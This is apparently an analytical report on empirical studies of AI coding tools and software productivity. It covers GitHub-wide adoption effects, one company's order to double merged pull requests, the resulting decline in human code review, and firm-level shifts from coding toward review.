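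METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the true gain, because the model usually gave longer estimates than people did and some of the work would not have been worth doing by hand. The method may also miss time spent checking. It divided a person's time into ten-minute windows and counted only those in which the person typed a message to the agent. Someone who read the agent's code for half an hour without typing could appear to have spent almost no time on it.

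The most recent experiment is METR's pilot of 30 November 2026, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*. All participants had eight hours to make the same script for training an AI model run faster, and each was randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Nobody had to work without AI, which removes the main reason for refusing to take part, but it also means the result doesn't show how either model compares with working by hand. The task also suits AI better than most company software does, because a timer shows at once whether the script has become faster, while a reviewer of a payment system, for example, has no such simple measure.

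### From one developer to a company

The early-2025 trial counted the time a developer actively spent on a task, including checking their own work and making any corrections after review. It did not count the reviewer's hours or the days a change might wait for a reviewer.

A company pays for those hours as well. If AI saves the author 30 minutes on a change but the reviewer needs 40 minutes longer to understand it, a trial of this kind records a gain while the company loses ten minutes. But an author who checks AI-written code thoroughly may save the reviewer work. The developers in METR's trial all said they submitted only high-quality pull requests, and their reputations in their projects probably depended on it. An employee with a deadline may be more willing to leave the checking to a colleague.

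The trial also fixed the list of tasks in advance. This made its measure of speed more reliable, because developers could not look more productive by splitting one change into three. But it also meant that AI could not increase the number of changes waiting for approval, so the trial could not show whether reviewers become the bottleneck or whether a company would hire more of them.

Records from whole companies can show more. Across several hundred firms, Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that review took longer and more changes needed revision after agents arrived. Developers with AI tools can write much more code without releasing as much new software, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

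## 100,000 GitHub developers: from code written to software released

The MIT Sloan article summarises *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Together, AI tools led to about 180% more commits (saved bundles of related changes) but only about 30% more releases (numbered versions published for users). Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human work that AI has not sped up, such as reviewing pull requests and preparing releases.

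### How the comparison worked

The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete (such as the first version of GitHub Copilot), interactive agents (such as Claude Code) and autonomous agents (such as the cloud version of OpenAI's Codex). To date each developer's first use, the researchers relied on traces in public code, such as the settings file that Claude Code reads, and on confidential records at Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells GitHub Copilot.

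People often try a new tool at the start of a busy spell, so comparing their work before and after would exaggerate its effect. The researchers therefore paired each adopter with a developer from the same time of year, one year earlier, who had made a similar number of commits over 11 weeks and never took up the tools. They went back a year because many apparent non-users in 2025 were probably using AI privately. However, other changes on GitHub between the two years can look like effects of the tool. The researchers didn't need this comparison for code written by autonomous agents, because there was no such code before adoption.

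Demirer and colleagues prefer the estimates for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting is over. They also applied the method to two products without AI: GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, and Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on any computer. In the long run, commits rose 14% with GitHub Pro, which could be chance, and 23% with Docker. Commits rose 109% with interactive agents, so busy spells probably explain only a small part of that increase.

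### The gain at each stage

| Change after adoption | Lines of code | Files | Commits | PRs opened | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +51% | +36% | +11% | +14% | +10% |
| Interactive agents | +741% | +187% | +109% | +65% | +26% | +20% |
| Autonomous agents | +658% | +52% | +34% | +72% | +14% | not measured |

The combined figures come from adding up the rows and rounding. Commits rise by 40% with autocomplete, 140% when interactive agents are added, and 180% when autonomous agents are added too. The totals for projects and releases are 50% and 30%. The 30% excludes autonomous agents, which cannot publish a release themselves, so it is fairer to compare it with the 140% rise in commits from the other two generations. The rows also describe different people in different years, so Demirer and colleagues did not observe the whole gain in any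 one group of developers.

Pass-through is the percentage rise in software releases as a share of the percentage rise in code written, and it depends heavily on how one counts code. For interactive agents, it is 3% when code is counted in lines, 19% in commits and 31% in pull requests.

The pooled figure for releases also combines very different results for individual tools. Releases rose 29% among developers who started using Claude Code, but only 1% among those who started using GitHub's interactive agent. They did not rise at all among those who started using Codex, even though these developers' own commits nearly doubled. The tools may differ in quality, or they may attract different kinds of developer.

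These averages count each developer equally. If one person goes from two commits a week to four and another from 40 to 44, the average rise is 55%, but their combined commits rise only 14%. The least active developers gained most. Interactive agents made no measurable difference to releases among the tenth of developers who already had the most. A company's full-time engineers may have more in common with this group than with the average GitHub user.

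### The production model

To explain the pattern, Demirer and colleagues model software production as a series of stages. The first stage produces lines of code. Each later stage combines the previous stage's output with new effort, as when a developer assembles several commits into a PR. (Demirer also co-wrote the task-chain model, in which a company chooses how often a person checks the work.)

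AI can either assist a person at a stage, so that each hour of work produces more, or automate the stage and leave a person to review the result. With automation, usable output is the smaller of the amount the AI system produces and the amount people have time to review. If an agent makes 40 changes a week and a reviewer can check four an hour, five hours of review produce 20 usable changes, and the other 20 add nothing to output. Review time stops being a limit only if the agent's work needs no review.

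The output of a stage is

*output* = [*w* × *upstream*^ρ + (1 − *w*) × *effort*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here *upstream* is the output of the previous stage, *effort* is the work added at this stage, and *w* is the weight on upstream output. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, plenty of code can make up for a shortage of review, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output.

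Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3. Suppose both inputs start at 1 and have equal weights. If upstream output doubles and effort stays the same, the stage produces (0.5 × 2^−3 + 0.5)^(−1/3) = 1.21, a rise of 21%. If upstream output grows without limit while effort stays the same, the first term approaches zero and the stage's output approaches 0.5^(−1/3) = 1.26, a rise of 26%.

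If the company doubles upstream output and also puts 50% more work into the stage, output rises by 68% instead of 21%. As in Gans and Goldfarb's model, work at the later stages becomes more valuable, so companies have a reason to move people there. The researchers' calculation does not show whether they do, because it holds effort at the later stages fixed. According to MIT Sloan, Demirer suggests that companies start by making teams smaller. They can then put more resources into merging, releasing and maintaining software by retraining developers or hiring. He suggests they can also keep all their developers in their present roles and run more teams.

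The equal weights above are only for illustration. To estimate the actual weight and elasticity, the researchers used the results for autocomplete, because it directly affects only the first stage. Starting from the 228% rise in lines of code, they found that a weight of 0.75 and an elasticity of 0.25 best reproduced the smaller rises at the next five stages.

With these values, even unlimited code would raise releases by less than 10%, because the gain shrinks at every stage. A tool that raised the number of PRs by 20% would increase releases by as much. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, more than this limit. Demirer and colleagues think this is because agents also help with commits and PRs, and they expect the gap between code and releases to narrow if AI takes over more of the later stages.

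### How much of the shortfall is due to people

The study provides only indirect evidence about code review. The researchers had no record of reviewers' hours, and they counted PRs when developers opened them, not when teams merged them. With interactive agents, the gain falls from 109% for commits to 65% for PRs, and this drop occurs before a colleague would normally review anything. The further drop to 20% for releases could come from slow review, testing or decisions about what to include in a new version. Across public GitHub projects, the number of merged PRs has risen well above its earlier trend since the start of 2025, so review has not stopped the extra code from being merged.

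Some of that code probably got through without review, as many agent-written pull requests did in Agarwal and colleagues' 2025 data. Because the model assumes that unreviewed AI output is worthless, it cannot be used to prove that human review is needed.

Human work other than code review may limit releases more than review does. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), a review on the Muratbuffalo blog of the study with the same title, applies Amdahl's law to the gains in commits and releases. It estimates that each generation of tools has sped up only about 35% of the work behind a release, so the total gain could never exceed about 53%. The reviewer thinks the other 65% consists of finding and defining tasks, planning, and meetings. Amdahl's law concerns time, and commit counts are a crude substitute for it. Still, hiring more code reviewers will not help a team that is waiting for someone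 to decide what to build.

Another problem with the estimate of 0.25 is that Docker, which is not an AI tool, produces a similar pattern. The table compares the measured effects with the effects the fitted model predicts from the rise in lines of code alone.

| Change after adoption | Lines of code | Files | Commits | PRs opened | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete, measured | +228% | +51% | +36% | +11% | +14% | +10% |
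| Autocomplete, predicted | – | +54% | +30% | +19% | +13% | +9% |
| Docker, measured | +183% | +68% | +23% | +22% | +4% | +12% |
| Docker, predicted | – | +52% | +29% | +19% | +13% | +9% |

Docker users face human bottlenecks too, and some who adopted it in 2025 were probably also using AI. But GitHub Pro's subscribers joined in 2022, before coding agents existed, and their lines of code rose by 179%. That estimate is very imprecise (the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 340%), but it suggests that part of autocomplete's 228% rise has nothing to do with AI. Subtracting GitHub Pro's effects from autocomplete's would leave rises of 49% in lines and 25% in files. The first drop, from lines to files, would then be much less steep than the original drop from 228% to 51%, which is a large part of the reason the estimated elasticity is so low. Demirer and colleagues call the model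 highly stylised and its evidence suggestive, so other research should not treat 0.25 as a measured property of software teams.

For interactive agents, the gains in code are far larger than Docker's, so the comparison gives little reason to doubt them. The gain in releases is less certain because it is closer to Docker's, at 20% against 12%.

Agents tend to write wordier code, which explains some of the shortfall. With interactive agents, lines of code rose so much more than commits that the average commit may have become about four times as long. Some of those lines probably add nothing useful, though a reviewer still has to read them. But wordiness does not directly increase the number of commits, so it cannot explain why commits rose by 109% and releases by only 20%.

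The researchers measured releases by counting, for each week, the projects a developer had worked on in the past 12 weeks that published at least one release. This measure can miss real gains, because a project that publishes every Monday counts the same whether the new version contains three improvements or thirty. It can also rise when no project is releasing more often, because developers who contribute to more projects are credited with more releases. Interactive agents increased the number of projects people worked on by 26%, which could account for much of the 20% increase in releases.

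The release figures also exclude anyone whose projects had no releases in the 11 weeks before adoption. That removes about five in six of the Claude Code users, including any who published something after a long gap with AI's help.

### New apps and their users

Demirer and colleagues also checked whether more software was reaching the public through four online marketplaces. On Apple's App Store, the number of new apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. The number of new Android apps on Google Play had been falling for years but recovered modestly. New releases on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, did not accelerate.

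People did not use more of this software. The researchers added up the downloads that each month's new Android apps and Chrome extensions received in their first three months. For Apple apps, they counted users' ratings because Apple does not publish downloads. The totals were flat for Apple and Android and kept falling for Chrome. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

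Newer figures from the research firm Sensor Tower show a similar pattern. Tilley (2026) reported in *The Vibe Coding Effect?* that 235,800 new apps appeared on the App Store in the first quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. By the end of June, the year's total was almost 560,000, according to TechSpot (2026), but downloads had risen only 3% in 2025 and 2% so far in 2026.

The extra apps may have helped some people find one that suited them better. Demirer and colleagues conclude that they did not, because a growing share failed to reach a modest audience. That conclusion is too strong, because the number of new Apple apps with at least ten ratings rose from roughly 9,000 a month in early 2025 to 11,000 in early 2026, based on Sensor Tower's counts and the researchers' shares. People who switched to a better app would benefit even if total use did not increase.

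The app stores are weak evidence of a shortage of reviewers. TechSpot attributes the surge mainly to people with little or no coding experience, and says many of the apps copy existing ones or do not work properly. More careful checking might have improved some of them and stopped others from being published. But even good apps compete for limited attention, and Demirer and colleagues could not separate the effect of poor quality from that of being hard to notice. If the problem is weak demand, hiring more engineers to check and finish the apps would raise costs without attracting many more users.

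### Software inside companies

Most of the software that companies write for their own use is outside this data. A bank's payment system, for example, is not in an app store, and its code is usually in a private repository. In November 2025, the researchers could identify only 24% of the people using GitHub's autonomous agent, because the rest used it only on private code. Those they could identify did 73% of their agent work on public code, so the study describes them fairly well, but they may not resemble company engineers. A company can also require a second person to approve every change, which many small public projects do not.

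Counting public releases would also miss software that a company used to buy and now builds with AI. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026 in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. Such tools can be useful without a public release or many users. The survey did not establish how much money the organisations saved or whether their own versions were reliable. Spending on bought software still grew as a share of US investment. Organisations that build their own tools also have to check and maintain them, which the software's seller used to do.

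## One company's order to double output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests (PRs) per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the result using data on 802 developers and 196,212 PRs from January 2024 to April 2026. The anonymous company, which sells software to other businesses, gave the researchers its private code records and AI usage logs but took no part in the analysis. The study therefore covers paid engineers working on private code and reviewing each other's changes, which public GitHub data mostly miss.

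Conditions were unusually favourable because the company is young, puts no limit on what developers spend on AI tools and encourages them to experiment. Developers mostly used Cursor at first and began moving to Claude Code in July 2025. By April 2026, about 90% of PRs carried the company's label for AI-authored changes. He and colleagues regard their results as close to the most a company could have expected, not as typical.

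The average active developer submitted 21.2 PRs a month in the first four months of 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The officer's own measure, which counts only merged PRs and includes months in which an engineer submitted nothing, rose by a factor of 2.31, so the company reached its target about two months early.

### How much of the rise came from AI

Output could have risen for other reasons, such as pressure from the target or a busy period for the whole company. Comparing AI users with non-users would not solve this, because the developers who adopted AI early were already submitting far more PRs than the others. He and colleagues instead used a staggered difference-in-differences design. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Because developers started at different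 times, this design can separate the effect of starting from the effect of the date.

Their preferred model is

log *PRs* = α + γ + β × *AI* + δ × log(1 + *L*) + ε

Here α is the developer's usual level, γ is the effect of the calendar month on everyone, *AI* is 1 in months when the developer uses AI, and *L* is the number of lines AI has written for that developer so far. The estimates are 0.11 for β and 0.025 for δ. For a developer with 50,000 AI-written lines, the two AI terms add up to 0.38, and e^0.38 is 1.46, a gain of 46%. This matches the gain the researchers report for the level of use in April 2026.

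So AI use raised a developer's output by about 46%, and the rest of the doubling came from changes that AI users and non-users shared. Some of those changes may also be due to AI. For example, faster automated review would help even a developer who writes every line by hand. However, δ may overestimate the benefit of practice, because a developer who submits more PRs for any reason also accumulates more AI-written lines.

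A looser adjustment for the date gave a larger estimate than the preferred model, while three other methods gave smaller ones:

| Estimate | Rise in a developer's monthly PRs |
|---|---|
| Adoption and accumulated use, with one adjustment for the period after the order | 72% |
| Adoption and accumulated use, adjusted for each month (preferred) | 46% |
| Average effect of adoption, adjusted for each month | 22% |
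| Average effect of adoption, compared only with developers who had not yet adopted | 18% (could be chance) |
| Average effect of adoption, with output without AI predicted from months before adoption and from non-users | 14% (could be chance) |

The last two methods avoid comparing later adopters with early ones, who make a poor comparison when an effect grows over time because their own output is still changing. But this leaves few people to compare with. In the final months, only 36 developers had any month without recorded AI use. A third of the 113 developers classed as never using AI, based on the logs, had also submitted at least one AI-labelled PR, so some of the comparison group had probably benefited from AI.

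He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. That is plausible, but once they adjusted for the calendar month, output rose in the first month after adoption and did not climb steadily afterwards. The effect in the following months was between about 20% and 40%, depending on the method. The extra gain in the preferred estimate depends on the link between output and accumulated use, which is the part most exposed to reverse causation. They also could not tell whether developers improved through practice or because better models came out in the same months.

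A larger study, *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026), found a similar figure by comparing 16,223 Microsoft engineers with themselves over 43 weeks. The engineers completed an estimated 40.5% more PRs in the weeks when they used Copilot most than in weeks when they did not use it, at the same measured coding effort. This study is also observational, and engineers may use Copilot most in weeks when the work suits it.

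Most of the gain at the company with the target came from developers submitting more PRs on each working day, though longer hours explain a little of it. After adopting AI, developers were active on about one more day a month, which accounts for at most about a fifth of the gain at April 2026 usage. The share of their activity outside normal hours also rose, from 7% to 11%.

### Whether engineers gamed the target

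A target for merged pull requests gives engineers a reason to split one change into three. *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, by Google's software delivery research group DORA, describes similar behaviour at companies that rank staff by AI use. Some developers reportedly ran agents on pointless projects to climb the rankings.

The median PR grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%, which suggests that engineers were not mainly splitting their work into smaller PRs. Total lines changed per developer rose about 2.4 times, faster than the number of PRs.

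Wordier code could produce the same pattern. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* reports that the median PR in the vendor's data grew from 44 lines to 72 between July 2025 and June 2026, and attributes the growth to AI's wordiness. If the same change now takes about 1.6 times as many lines, the rise in lines at this company reflects only about 1.5 times as much work, and engineers could have split some changes without it showing in the line counts. The number of files per PR is better evidence because it depends less on wordiness. Splitting would normally have reduced that number, but it stayed about the same.

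He and colleagues also sorted PRs by title and branch name to see whether engineers had padded the count with easy work. They estimate that, at April 2026 usage, PRs for new features had grown 2.1 times and PRs for maintenance, such as updating outside software, 1.9 times, compared with 1.8 times for all PRs. So routine work did not drive the increase. But a title does not show how much a change accomplished, and a third of the PRs fitted none of the categories. Comparing the company with similar ones that adopted AI without a public target would be a stronger test.

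### Old code and senior engineers

The gain was much larger in newer code. Adopting AI raised a developer's monthly PRs by 44% in repositories from 2022 or later and by 12% in older ones. The 12% rise could be due to chance, but the difference between newer and older repositories is unlikely to be. These estimates do not adjust for each calendar month, so they are comparable with the overall estimate without that adjustment, 42%, rather than the preferred 46%.

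This fits METR's early-2025 trial, which found a slowdown on large, long-established projects. A bank with decades of software may therefore gain much less than this young company did. It may also need to check each change more carefully, because a reviewer has to consider more things the change could break.

Seniority made little difference among engineers:

| Level | Rise in monthly PRs after adopting AI |
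|---|---|
| Individual contributors | 27% |
| Senior engineers | 42% |
| Staff engineers (above senior) | 39% |
| Principal engineers (above staff) | 38% |
| Managers | 86% |

The estimates in the first four rows are statistically indistinguishable, and the one for principals is based on only 16 people. Managers had the largest percentage gain, but they had written little code before, so a few extra PRs amount to a large percentage increase. He and his colleagues think AI made it easier for managers to return to coding after losing touch with the details.

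The company's senior engineers submitted about 40% more changes of their own, which suggests that they had not become full-time supervisors of other people's agents. They may still have spent much of the day supervising their own agents, because an engineer who directs an agent and reads its work before submitting it counts as the author. The company's records do not show how long that reading took.

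### Where the checking went

The number of PRs at the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had roughly twice as many PRs on average.

Total output rose faster than output per developer because the number of active developers also grew, to about 1.5 times its earlier level (3.1 divided by 2.09). The number of reviewers grew by the same factor, as one would expect if the new engineers reviewed code as an ordinary part of their job. There is no sign that the company built up a separate group of reviewers. A young company might also have hired these engineers without AI.

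Reviewers did not examine twice as many changes with the same care. The share of PRs that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Combining these shares with the rise in volume gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 PRs the company used to handle:

| What a human reviewer did | Before | April 2026 |
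|---|---|---|
| Wrote at least one comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review the PR | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Total human review increased, but the average change received less of it. The number of pull requests with a written comment rose by two-thirds, while approvals without comment almost tripled and unreviewed changes rose ninefold. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with a comment each month, but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment.

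To keep commenting on 39% of PRs, reviewers would have had to comment on 121 instead of 65. At the pace they were working, that would have taken nearly twice as many reviewers. The order to double output meant that the company needed more checking to keep its old standard of human review, but the company lowered the standard instead.

AI took over much of the reviewing. The share of PRs that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, overtaking human review shortly after the order. Late in the period, the company also began letting AI approve some changes, as other companies do based on a risk score for each change. A human approval without comments may be less careless than it looks if the AI reviewer has already found the problems and the author has fixed them. But the person may also have approved the code without reading it, and the records don't show which happened.

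After the order, AI-labelled pull requests that people reviewed took about 20% longer than other pull requests to go from the first human review to the merge. They also attracted about 9% more human comments, but went through no more rounds of revision. These figures compare pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size. The researchers interpret the delay as reviewers engaging more with the code. It could also be waiting time, because a change left overnight while its reviewer is busy takes many hours longer to merge without adding to anyone's workload.

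As volume grew in 2025, the 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge rose to a peak of about 66 hours for all merged PRs. It fell in early 2026 because fewer PRs went through careful review, which never became faster than it had been before the surge. For PRs that received a written human comment, the same measure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge.

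This differs from the average pattern that Chen and Stratton found across several hundred firms, where reviews drew more comments after agents arrived.

### Merges, reverts and later fixes

Quality did not visibly drop with less human review. The share of PRs that the company merged stayed about flat, and the share it later reverted fell slightly, if at all. After the order, AI-labelled PRs were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverted than other PRs by the same author in the same month. He et al. warn that the label may go to safer changes, so this does not prove that AI writes safer code.

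They also checked whether authors had to repair their AI-written changes soon after merging them. Within seven days of an AI-labelled PR, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository than after other PRs. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, which faulty code would not explain. The researchers concluded that these authors were generally busier. The small difference between the two increases could easily be due to chance, as could the difference after 14 days.

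All three measures could miss a serious decline. A steady merge rate is weak evidence of steady quality when reviewers approve more changes without comment, because less careful reviewers reject fewer bad changes. Engineers revert a change only when they notice a fault, trace it to that change and decide that undoing it is better than patching it. A security hole or a design that makes the next change harder may go unnoticed for months. The test for later fixes counts only repairs by the original author, so it misses repairs by colleagues. The company releases every merged change automatically, so a fault missed in review goes straight to customers, but the study has no data on outages or customer complaints.

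One result does suggest that repair may have grown. At April 2026 usage, bug-fix PRs had increased 2.6 times, more than any other kind. By that estimate, more than a quarter of the added PRs were fixes, compared with about one in seven PRs before the order. Engineers may have used AI to clear old bugs that nobody had found time for, which would be a gain. Or they may have been fixing faults in the new code, in which case some of the apparent output is oversight labour. He and colleagues had no access to the company's list of reported bugs, which could have shown when each fault appeared. Part of the increase may also come from how AI words PR titles.

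### What each added change cost

Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. A rough calculation is to divide the $856 by the number of PRs each developer added:

| Estimate of the gain | Added PRs per developer per month | Claude Code cost per added PR |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rise, from 21.2 to 44.3 | 23.1 | $37 |
| Rise tied to AI use, 1.46 times | 9.8 | $88 |

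Neither figure includes labour, the company's other AI tools or the cost of faults that reached customers. The second figure better reflects what the spending achieved, because the first attributes the effects of other changes at the company to Claude Code. If the true gain was closer to the weaker estimates, each added PR cost even more.

Even $88 is small compared with an engineer's pay. If an engineer costs the company $15,000 a month, an invented but plausible figure, the 21.2 PRs of early 2025 cost about $700 each in pay alone. At that rate, an hour of review by a colleague costs a little over $90, which would double the cost of an added change. For this company, then, the amount of human review matters more to the economics than the price of the tool.

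Few companies were spending this much. Anthropic says Claude Code costs its business customers an average of $150–250 per developer per month. Jellyfish's *Is Tokenmaxxing Cost Effective?*, which uses the analytics firm's own data from early 2026, estimates that AI use cost about $52 a month for the median user and about $691 for a user at the 90th percentile. The average developer at the company with the doubling target therefore spent more on AI than 90% of the users in Jellyfish's data. A company that spends a quarter as much may not get the same gain.

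Some employers have since limited AI spending. Landymore (2026) reported in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* that Uber capped it at $1,500 a month per employee, after one of its executives said the productivity gains were not clear enough to justify the cost. The average developer in this study could have spent three-quarters more and still stayed within that cap.

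## 655 firms: whether engineers moved from coding to review

At the company with the doubling target, people reviewed a smaller share of changes, but other companies seem to have put more work into review. Harvard economists Chen and Stratton used records from several hundred firms to estimate how adopting coding agents affects coding, review, finished work and employment. In their latest estimates, labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. This is the closest result to the claim, but the percentages alone don't show whether the extra review cancelled the saving in coding.

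The paper first appeared in January 2026. The August version covers 718 firms up to March 2026, and the November version covers 655 firms up to August 2026. The November figures used here come from a newsletter summary by the software writer Chris Woodruff, *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026). A German podcast episode, Software Architektur im Stream's *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), gives the same sample of 720,542 developers at 655 firms.

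### The data and the comparison

The data come from the analytics firm Jellyfish, whose customers use its software to track their engineering teams. The software combines staff records, code submissions from systems such as GitHub, calendar entries, and records of who used GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. It also includes data from Jira, a program where teams list their tasks, called issues, and mark them as resolved. Jellyfish checked the manuscript for confidential information but not for scientific content.

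The August version uses about 300 million recorded events, such as code submissions and meetings, and the November version uses 445 million. The November version covers five more months but fewer firms, so the extra months are unlikely to explain an increase of nearly half. The researchers probably changed more than the end date, so a difference between the two versions doesn't measure how much the tools improved over the summer.

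Chen and Stratton use a staggered difference-in-differences design, as the study of the doubling target did, but compare firms instead of individual developers. Suppose one firm adopts agents in June and another in December. If approval time rises between those dates by 12 hours at the first firm and 2 hours at the second, the estimated effect of the agents is 10 hours.

This comparison works only if the two firms would have changed in the same way without agents. Chen and Stratton argue that the date of adoption depends largely on procurement. A firm has to gather information, get security and legal approval and run a small pilot, and how long this takes probably has little to do with how fast the firm is growing. Their argument is plausible if both firms want the tool, but less convincing if one rushes the purchase because it has just promised customers a new product, or buys agents as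 part of a reorganisation that also changes who approves code.

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), a study of GitHub Copilot and employment, deals with this problem by comparing firms whose contracts came up for review earlier with those whose contracts came up later. A firm's contract review is less likely than its decision to adopt a tool to coincide with a change in its plans.

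Dating adoption by firm also makes the measured effects smaller. If only half of a firm's engineers use agents and each of them writes 60% more code, the firm's average rises by 30%. Chen and Stratton say this is probably why their estimates are lower than those of studies that follow individual users.

### More code and a little more finished work

| After a firm adopts agents | August version | November version |
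|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved Jira issues | no significant change | +13.7% (borderline) |
| Review time | +49% | +56.1% (submission to approval) |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

Coding assistants had much smaller effects than agents. In the August version, they raised lines of code by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the rise in commits was statistically significant. Assistants did not measurably increase the number of resolved issues in either version.

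A resolved issue is a better measure of finished work than a pull request, because a team resolves an issue only once the code is in use. The August version also counted completed "epics", which are whole projects or features, and found no significant rise in those either. Its estimates ruled out an increase in output of more than 12%. Code increased by 30%, so pass-through was at most 40% based on lines of code, or about half based on pull requests. By Woodruff's figures, pass-through in the November version was 31% for lines and 38% for pull requests.

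The November estimate of 13.7% is slightly above the August version's ceiling. The later data include more months after adoption and newer agents, so the gain may have grown, but the change of sample could also explain the higher estimate. The paper describes the result as borderline, so the true effect could be close to zero or well above 13.7%.

Agents might also have led teams to take on bigger tasks, in which case the number of issues would understate the gain. To check this, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no change in the average predicted time. This check cannot detect improvements that nobody recorded as a task. In its summary of an early version of the study, Jellyfish suggests that engineers may spend the time they save on testing, more thorough reviews or tidying up old code, all of which could be valuable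 without increasing the number of finished features.

### Slower approval and more revisions

According to Woodruff's account of the November version, changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and reviews took 58.5% longer once they had started. The total time to approval rose by 56.1%, less than either stage. If the two stages added up to the total, its rise would fall between theirs, so the averages probably cover different sets of pull requests. The figures still suggest that the time before review and the time in review grew by a similar percentage.

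Reviewers also asked for changes on a larger share of pull requests, up from 13% to about 25% in the August version of the paper, according to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026). An AI system wrote that article, so it should be treated with caution, but its figures for coding and output match those in the paper's introduction. Pull requests did not get significantly larger, so their size does not explain the increase.

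These delays measure elapsed time rather than work, as at the company with the doubling target. A longer wait doesn't necessarily reduce output. If a team submits ten changes a day and approval time rises from two days to three, the queue grows from 20 changes to 30, but the team still completes ten changes a day once the queue stops growing. Output falls behind only if the queue keeps growing, if engineers abandon changes, or if they spend so much time on revisions that they start less new work. The jump in requested revisions is therefore better evidence of a bottleneck than the delay is.

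Woodruff had written two days earlier that most teams respond to large amounts of AI-written code by approving it without reading it properly. He withdrew this claim after seeing the study, because reviews at these firms had become slower and drew more comments. However, the averages do not fully settle whether reviewers became more careful. If a firm lets its easiest changes through without review, the changes that people still review will be harder, and the average review will take longer even if nobody is more careful. Woodruff and colleagues found this combination of less review and slow approval at the company with the doubling target.

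Pipeline Mag reports that nearly 80% of the firms had adopted AI review tools by March 2026, but that the tools appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests. At the company with the target, they appeared on 84%. Despite their limited use, the firms' tools wrote 23.3% of all review comments. People still did most of the reviewing, which helps to explain why more code meant longer waits.

### Whether review cancelled the saving

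The 22.7% fall in coding labour and the 43.4% rise in review labour are measured from different baselines. If engineers spent 100 hours on coding and 10 on review before adoption, they saved 22.7 hours of coding and added 4.3 hours of review. The extra review would cancel the whole saving only if engineers had spent at least 52% as many hours on review as on coding before adoption (0.227 ÷ 0.434 = 0.52).

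| Review hours before, per 100 hours of coding | Coding hours saved | Review hours added | Share of the saving cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22.7 | 4.3 | 19% |
| 25 | 22.7 | 10.9 | 48% |
| 52 | 22.7 | 22.6 | about 100% |
| 75 | 22.7 | 32.6 | 143% |

Woodruff gives percentages but no hours. Monperrus's figure for large organisations, that developers spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, offers a rough guide. An engineer who works 40 hours a week might spend 5 on review and 16 on coding (the coding figure is invented). Coding would then fall by 3.6 hours and review would rise by 2.2, so the engineer would save about an hour and a half, and the extra review would use up about 60% of the time saved on coding. It would use up all of that time only if the engineer had been coding for less than ten hours a week.

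This reading assumes that total labour could change. Economic models of this kind often fix the total and let a firm divide it between tasks. If Chen and Stratton's estimates come from such a model, with coding and review as the only two tasks, every hour that leaves coding must go to review. The two percentages would then imply that engineers spent about 66% of this time coding and 34% reviewing before adoption, and 51% and 49% afterwards. They would show how the firm reallocated its people but not whether it saved labour, because the model would assume that the total stayed the same. Woodruff does not mention whether the total was fixed, so the percentages are better evidence of a shift towards review than of its net effect on total labour.

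Jellyfish's records include no timesheets, so the researchers must have inferred labour from other activity. If the figures for review labour and pull requests both refer to a firm's totals, review labour per pull request rose by only about 6% (1.434 ÷ 1.357 ≈ 1.06), and most of the extra review labour came from the larger number of changes. The idea that each AI-written change needs more checking would then have much weaker support than the 58.5% rise in the length of reviews, a measure of delay, would suggest.

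On the other hand, the 43.4% probably leaves out engineers' checking and fixing of their own code, which likely counts as coding. If so, the time spent writing code fell by more than 22.7%.

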